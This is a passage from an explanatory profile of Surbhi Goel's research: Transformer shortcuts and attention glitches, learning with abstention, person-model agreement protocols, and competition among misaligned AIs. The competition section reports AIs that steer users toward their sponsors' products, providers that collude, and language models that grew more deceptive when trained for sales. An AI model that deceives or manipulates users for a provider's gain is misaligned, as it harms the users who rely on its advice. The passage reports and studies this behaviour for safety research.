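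The high scores also depended on the test sequences resembling the training sequences. A network that solves parity by counting has to learn which counts are odd from the counts in its training data. A random sequence of 100 bits contains between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time, and almost never contains 80. When Liu and colleagues changed the share of ones in the test sequences, accuracy fell, especially on counts that were rare in training. It also dropped sharply on sequences longer than any in training. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

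They fixed this by training the Transformer to write each intermediate state on a "scratchpad" and to favour recent positions when deciding what to write next. For parity, each step then depends only on the last state and the next bit, so the Transformer has just four cases to learn, all common in training, and doesn't need to count the 1s. It kept its perfect accuracy on longer sequences and on those with unusual numbers of 1s. But it had to take *T* steps one after another, so it lost the shortcut's speed advantage.

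Language models now routinely write out intermediate steps in this way, which is usually called "chain of thought". In September 2026, *Ceiling of a Task* examined when a Transformer can do without these steps.

### Sporadic errors in a one-bit memory

The parity shortcut fails on unusual totals because it relies on counting. After Goel moved to Penn, she and her Microsoft colleagues found that Transformers also make mistakes on a task that involves no counting. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), they asked networks to remember one bit. Each instruction in a sequence is "write", "read" or "ignore", followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the network has to repeat the bit that followed the most recent "write". Two Transformer layers are enough to do this perfectly.

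In the training sequences, about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The networks seemed to master these sequences, but made occasional errors when 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so that the last "write" was often far back, and also when only 10% were. The errors varied from run to run and even within a single run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as many examples made no errors in any of 100 runs.

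Part of the reason is how attention weights earlier positions. It gives each one a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the right position scores 5 points higher than each of the others, its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times as large as each of theirs. That gives it 60% of the total weight among 100 positions, but only 22% among 512. Training the network to concentrate its attention made errors about ten times rarer but did not eliminate them, because concentrated attention can still land on the wrong "write".

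Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers to look for a way to eliminate these glitches. Bigger networks and more data of the same kind helped a little. Including the rare kinds of sequence in the training data helped by far the most, but even then only six of 25 runs had no detectable errors. They suggested that similar glitches cause some of the "hallucinations" in which a chatbot contradicts a text it has just been given. They did not test this, and pointed out that testing it would be hard in a real language model, where nobody controls the training data so precisely.

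They also called for designs that combine the speed of Transformers with the reliability of recurrent networks, and several groups have since worked on this. *Rational Transductors* (2026) adds a recurrent state to a Transformer and computes it in about log *T* rounds, using the same pairwise composition as the shortcut. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) covers models in which attention looks up information and recurrent layers track the state. It proves, without assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, that such hybrids have an advantage even when the models may use a short scratchpad.

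### Faster training on less data

Goel returned to parity in May 2026. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) showed that a network can learn faster by going over a small dataset repeatedly, contrary to the usual advice to train on as much data as possible. The first author is Jingwen Liu of Columbia. The co-authors include Bingbin Liu, the first author of the automata and flip-flop papers, and Ezra Edelman of Penn, who is a different person from Benjamin Edelman.

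In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used the parity of six secret bits in 20-bit strings. Training on all 1,048,576 possible strings took more than 2,000 steps. Training on a random 16,384 of them took 1,500 steps, and each step required 1/64 of the computation because it covered fewer examples. They estimated that this reduced total computation by a factor of about 100.

Their explanation involves the balance between a network's two layers. The first layer has to find the secret bits, but the size of its updates depends on the second layer's weights, which start out very small. Over all possible strings, almost nothing pushes those weights to grow. But a small sample contains accidental patterns, and training on it repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction. As the second layer's weights grow, the first layer learns faster. With fresh examples at every step, the accidental patterns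 would tend to cancel out.

If this is right, the labels in the early phase should not matter, and the experiments confirmed it. Networks trained first on a small set with random labels and then on a large set with the true ones learned about as fast as networks that had the true labels throughout. The advantage of the small dataset also shrank or disappeared when the researchers set the starting weights or learning rates of each layer separately. Repeating data is therefore one way to correct a poor balance between layers without searching for better settings.

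The theorem covers a simpler case, with two secret bits and at most *n*² examples in the small dataset. For 20-bit inputs, that is at most 400 examples, far fewer than in the experiment. The effect was stronger in deeper networks and on harder tasks. Liu and colleagues do not expect to see it directly when training on most ordinary web text, which already contains many near-duplicates, but they think it may matter for structured tasks such as formal reasoning. They cite another group's 2026 result that language models fine-tuned for mathematics and coding can also do better with more passes over fewer examples.

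The paper also limits how much the Fourier gap explains. Goel and her co-authors showed in 2022 that the gradient over all possible strings points to the secret bits. But to exploit this quickly, training would need a learning rate on the order of *n*^*k*, which is 64 million for 20 bits and six secret positions. Rates that high are unusable in practice, and raising the rate did not consistently speed up learning in the 2026 experiments.

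## Guarantees for AI systems that abstain, agree and compete

In Goel's flip-flop experiments, networks that seemed to have mastered a task still made errors on unusual sequences. Nobody can yet inspect a large network and list the inputs on which it will fail. Much of her work at Penn is therefore on guarantees that come from the rules for using a model and do not require understanding its inner workings. Under these rules, the model may decline to answer, exchange predictions with a person until the two agree, or have to compete with other models for the same user.

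### Declining to answer

When a medical model is given a case unlike any in its training data, referring the patient to a doctor is safer than guessing, but a model that refers every patient is useless. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues formalized this trade-off as a game of *T* rounds in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023).

Nature draws the ordinary inputs from a fixed distribution, such as the usual patients of one hospital. In any round, an adversary may inject an input of its own choice instead. The learner sees the input but not where it came from, and either predicts a yes-or-no label or abstains. It then sees the correct label. The adversary can choose strange inputs but cannot falsify labels, because one fixed rule from a known class determines all of them. The learner's total error is

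(wrong predictions on any input) + (abstentions on ordinary inputs).

Abstaining on an injected input costs nothing, so the adversary cannot run up the error just by injecting more.

A blood test might give readings between 0 and 1, with patients ill if their reading is at or above an unknown cutoff. The highest reading so far in a healthy patient is 0.42, and the lowest in an ill patient is 0.47. The learner can safely call 0.30 healthy and 0.60 ill, and it abstains on 0.45, so it never makes a wrong prediction. If it had to answer every time, an adversary could keep choosing readings inside the remaining gap and cause mistakes indefinitely.

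Ordinary patients rarely fall in the gap. Among *n* + 1 ordinary readings, only the two nearest the cutoff, one on each side, could lie in the gap left by the others. The latest reading is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so the probability that it is one of those two is at most 2/(*n* + 1). The average number of abstentions is therefore at most 14 over 1,000 ordinary patients and at most 28 over a million. Injected readings can only narrow the gap, so these bounds still hold when they are present.

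A learner that predicts only when it is certain fails on slightly more complex rules. Suppose patients are ill only when their reading lies inside some unknown range. Until the learner has seen an ill patient, any new reading might lie in that range, so it would abstain on one healthy patient after another. The learner therefore has to guess sometimes, and Goel and colleagues designed an algorithm that guesses only when a mistake would rule out many possible rules.

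The algorithm uses "shattering" to measure how much is still undecided. A class of rules shatters *k* inputs if its rules can give those inputs every possible combination of labels. The largest such *k* is the class's VC dimension, *d*. Cutoffs have *d* = 1, because no cutoff labels a lower reading ill and a higher one healthy. Ranges have *d* = 2.

Starting with *k* = *d*, the algorithm computes the probability that the rules still consistent with the data shatter *k* fresh ordinary inputs. For each new input, it computes what this probability would become under each label. If both labels would leave the probability at 60% or more of its current value, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the probability higher, so every mistake cuts the probability by at least 40%. Once the probability falls to *T*^(−*k*), the algorithm reduces *k* by 1.

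The theorem as stated bounds the expected number of wrong predictions over *T* rounds by *d*² log *T* and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs by 6*d*, however many inputs the adversary injects. For ranges, where *d* = 2, the bounds are about 28 mistakes and 12 abstentions in 1,000 rounds. In a million rounds, the bound on mistakes rises to about 55, while the bound on abstentions stays at 12.

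The theorem assumes that the learner can compute exact probabilities under the distribution of ordinary inputs. It also needs a class with a small VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000, which is modest for a neural network, the bound allows almost 14 million mistakes in a million rounds and so guarantees nothing. The result shows what abstention makes possible in principle, but the algorithm could not be used with a chatbot.

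### The price of an unknown distribution

In 2023, Goel and colleagues could drop the assumption of a known distribution only for classes with *d* = 1 and for box-shaped rules, and the error then grew roughly as √*T* instead of log *T*. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this growth is unavoidable for some classes, even when *d* = 1.

Their hard case is a large tree with a secret path from the root to a leaf. Each input is a node, labeled positive if it lies on the path. The adversary divides the *T* rounds into about √*T* blocks. In each block, the learner sees about √*T* children of one node on the path, and only one of those children continues the path. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are ordinary, and the adversary injects the inputs in all the other blocks.

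The learner cannot distinguish the ordinary block from the others, so each abstention has about a 1 in √*T* chance of counting as an error. Predicting "negative" is wrong as often, up to a constant factor, because the learner cannot determine which child is on the path. Either choice adds on the order of 1/√*T* expected errors per round, or √*T* in total. For a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000, while log *T* is about 14.

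Edelman and Goel also found a learner for rules that divide a plane with a straight line. It predicts only when a mistake would sharply reduce a score that measures the remaining uncertainty over many small groups of past examples. Over *T* rounds, its error grows roughly as *T*^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10,000 for a million rounds, or 1%. Avrim Blum and colleagues had shown in 2021 that an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples to the training data can defeat any learner of such rules that must always answer. In Edelman and Goel's setting, an attacker who uses many injected examples to cause one error achieves little, as long as the learner abstains on the injected examples or labels them correctly.

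*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended abstention to sequences of actions. For example, a car trained by imitation on dry, sunny roads would pull over in a blizzard once policies that all fit its training data gave different next actions.

### Agreement between a person and a model

A person who takes over a case often has information the model lacks. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) considered a model trained on far more patients than any doctor sees, and a doctor who can notice how a patient reacts to touch. They wanted the two to reach a better prediction together than either could make alone.

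In the simplest version, the model outputs a probability that the patient is ill, the doctor responds with their own estimate, the model revises its estimate, and they continue taking turns until the two estimates differ by less than ε. Both then learn the outcome, and the process repeats the next day with a new patient.

The idea goes back to Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. In 2005, Scott Aaronson showed that such people come close to agreement after a limited number of messages, however complicated the subject. Both results assume that each side updates its beliefs perfectly, which can require an impossible amount of computation.

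Collina and colleagues replaced perfect rationality with a condition they call conversation calibration. For the model to meet it, half of the patients must turn out to be ill on the days when the doctor predicts 30% and the model then predicts 50%. The same kind of match must hold for every other pair of predictions and every round. The doctor has to meet the corresponding condition when replying to the model. Perfectly rational forecasters satisfy conversation calibration, but much simpler ones can too.

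The condition forces the two sides together because each revision makes the predictions more accurate. On the days in the example, the doctor's 30% has an average squared error of 0.29, since half the errors are 0.7² and half are 0.3². The model's 50% has an error of 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two predictions, and this holds for any pair of numbers. If the two sides still differ by at least ε on more than a share δ of days, each further round lowers the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so this can last for at most

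1/(ε²δ) rounds.

For agreement to within 0.1 on 90% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds. That many would be impractical for a doctor, but this is the worst case, and real conversations could be much shorter. In another version, the two sides exchange only the treatments they recommend, and they agree when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values.

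An efficient algorithm can turn any existing model into one that approximately meets the condition, using only the model's predictions and the outcomes, so the guarantee can cover a black-box model. The doctor's half of the condition is harder to ensure because the protocol can't make a person calibrated. The guarantee holds over many days, not for each patient.

Two sides can agree without having pooled what they know, as a simple parity example shows. Suppose the doctor and the model each see one random bit, and the patient is ill exactly when the bits differ. Both predict 50% and agree immediately, although together they could have known the answer. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Globus-Harris and colleagues (2025) found conditions under which agreement does pool the information. They also proved that two perfectly rational forecasters who agree are at least as accurate as the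 best linear function of everything both have seen. The parity example is consistent with this result because no linear function of the two bits does better than always predicting 50%.

### Competition between misaligned AIs

Agreement protocols assume that both sides report their predictions honestly, but a company that provides an AI may have its own reasons to steer the user. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked whether a user can still do well with several AIs when none is aligned, meaning none pursues exactly the user's interests.

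One of their examples is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose three companies each sell one drug for a condition. Each company's AI scores each choice by the patient's health, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. Every AI is biased, but the average of the three scores is the patient's health plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Because the added 0.1 is the same for every drug, the average ranks the drugs correctly.

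In general, the provider of AI *i* gives a utility *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) between 0 and 1 to the user's action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and the user's own utility is *u*(*a*, *y*). The theorem requires that some non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and some constant *c*, satisfy

|Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. The user does not have to know the weights.

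Each provider then decides how its AI will behave. The user tests all the AIs and adopts the one that serves her best. Providers care about what she does even if she is using a rival's AI, just as a drug company cares about prescriptions whoever recommended them. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own AI while the others keep theirs. Collina and colleagues proved that in every such equilibrium the user's expected utility is at least

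(her utility with a perfectly aligned AI) − 2ε.

If an aligned AI would give her 0.80 and ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.70.

The proof is by contradiction. If the user were getting less than that, any provider could switch to an aligned AI and she would adopt it. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each likes the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. Any weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore at least as high for the current outcome as for the aligned one. One such average, up to a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for both outcomes, so the aligned outcome can be better for her by at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

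The same bound holds for a user who consults all the AIs at once, if a single aligned AI could lead her to her best action.

The experiments mostly tested whether a mix of AIs can match a person better than any single AI. Collina and colleagues made 100 AIs by rewording one prompt, then had them score 1,000 ethical scenarios and a set of films. On items not used to fit the mix's weights, the best mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI for ethics and 71% lower for films. A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single AI. Mixes of nine language models also came closer to people's answers to opinion surveys than the best single model did.

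In the main ethics test, a language model following a prompt played the "human", though the film ratings and survey answers came from people. The tests also measured average error, while the theorem needs the mix to be close on every possible outcome. The tests make the condition plausible but don't show that ε is small.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition, with up to six AIs and a few possible actions. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and usually did better. Adding a second AI often improved the user's results substantially.

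### Where the competition argument fails

Competition cannot correct a flaw that all the AIs share. If the three drug companies also profit from prescriptions in general, each AI might overvalue every drug by 0.2 relative to rest. Every weighted mix then has the same bias, and no constant can remove it because it applies to the drugs but not to rest. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, so the guarantee drops by 0.2, and adding a fourth AI with the same bias would not change this.

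Collina and colleagues showed that the condition is likely to hold when many AIs have errors that are independent and average out to zero. But with ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 AIs to reach ε = 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights, but a few large companies dominate the market and train their models on overlapping data.

Collusion breaks a different step of the argument, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains a provider could make by acting alone. If the providers agree never to offer an aligned AI and impose a penalty of 0.3 on any that does, a provider may keep to the agreement even when offering one would otherwise gain it up to 0.3. The same proof then guarantees the user only her utility with an aligned AI minus 2ε minus 0.3.

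The theorem also assumes that the user can tell how well each AI serves her. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou studied models that compete for an audience's approval instead. In their simulations, language models trained to sell more increased sales by 6.3% and deception by 14.0%. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes the user is never fooled, but many real markets are probably closer to El and Zou's simulations.

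Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized". They acknowledge that the providers may be unable to compute an equilibrium, that the user has to draw correct conclusions from what the AIs tell her, and that they assume all users have the same interests. They suggest studying how to audit whether a real market meets the condition. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* was a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Nobody appears to have published a direct critique of it.

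### Public views and funding

Goel's AI2050 project is about AI systems that converse and work with people in fields such as medicine and education. According to Schmidt Sciences, she aims to explain why these systems fail during conversations, predict the failures, and let the systems use the warning signs to "verifiably avoid risky decisions". The long-term goal is AI that is "safe by design". Her abstention papers prove guarantees of this sort for simple classes of rules, but none covers an open-ended conversation with a chatbot.

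In public, she talks mainly about trust and reliability. The Daily Pennsylvanian quoted her as wanting a theoretical foundation for why AI systems work "and more importantly, why they fail". She told Evans that this kind of understanding becomes "more important, not less" as society uses AI more widely. She spoke to Pappas about building a research community at Penn that would make AI "not just powerful, but provably reliable and safe".

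Goel appears to have made no public statement on whether AI could cause human extinction, when it might surpass human abilities, or how governments should regulate it.

Schmidt Sciences lists research grants to Goel from the US National Science Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Microsoft, without saying what each one funds. The competition paper acknowledges a grant from the UK institute, so the institute funded at least this work. The purpose of the OpenAI grant does not appear to be public. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the UK institute's £27 million Alignment Project, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, but no public document appears to connect Goel's grants to that fund.
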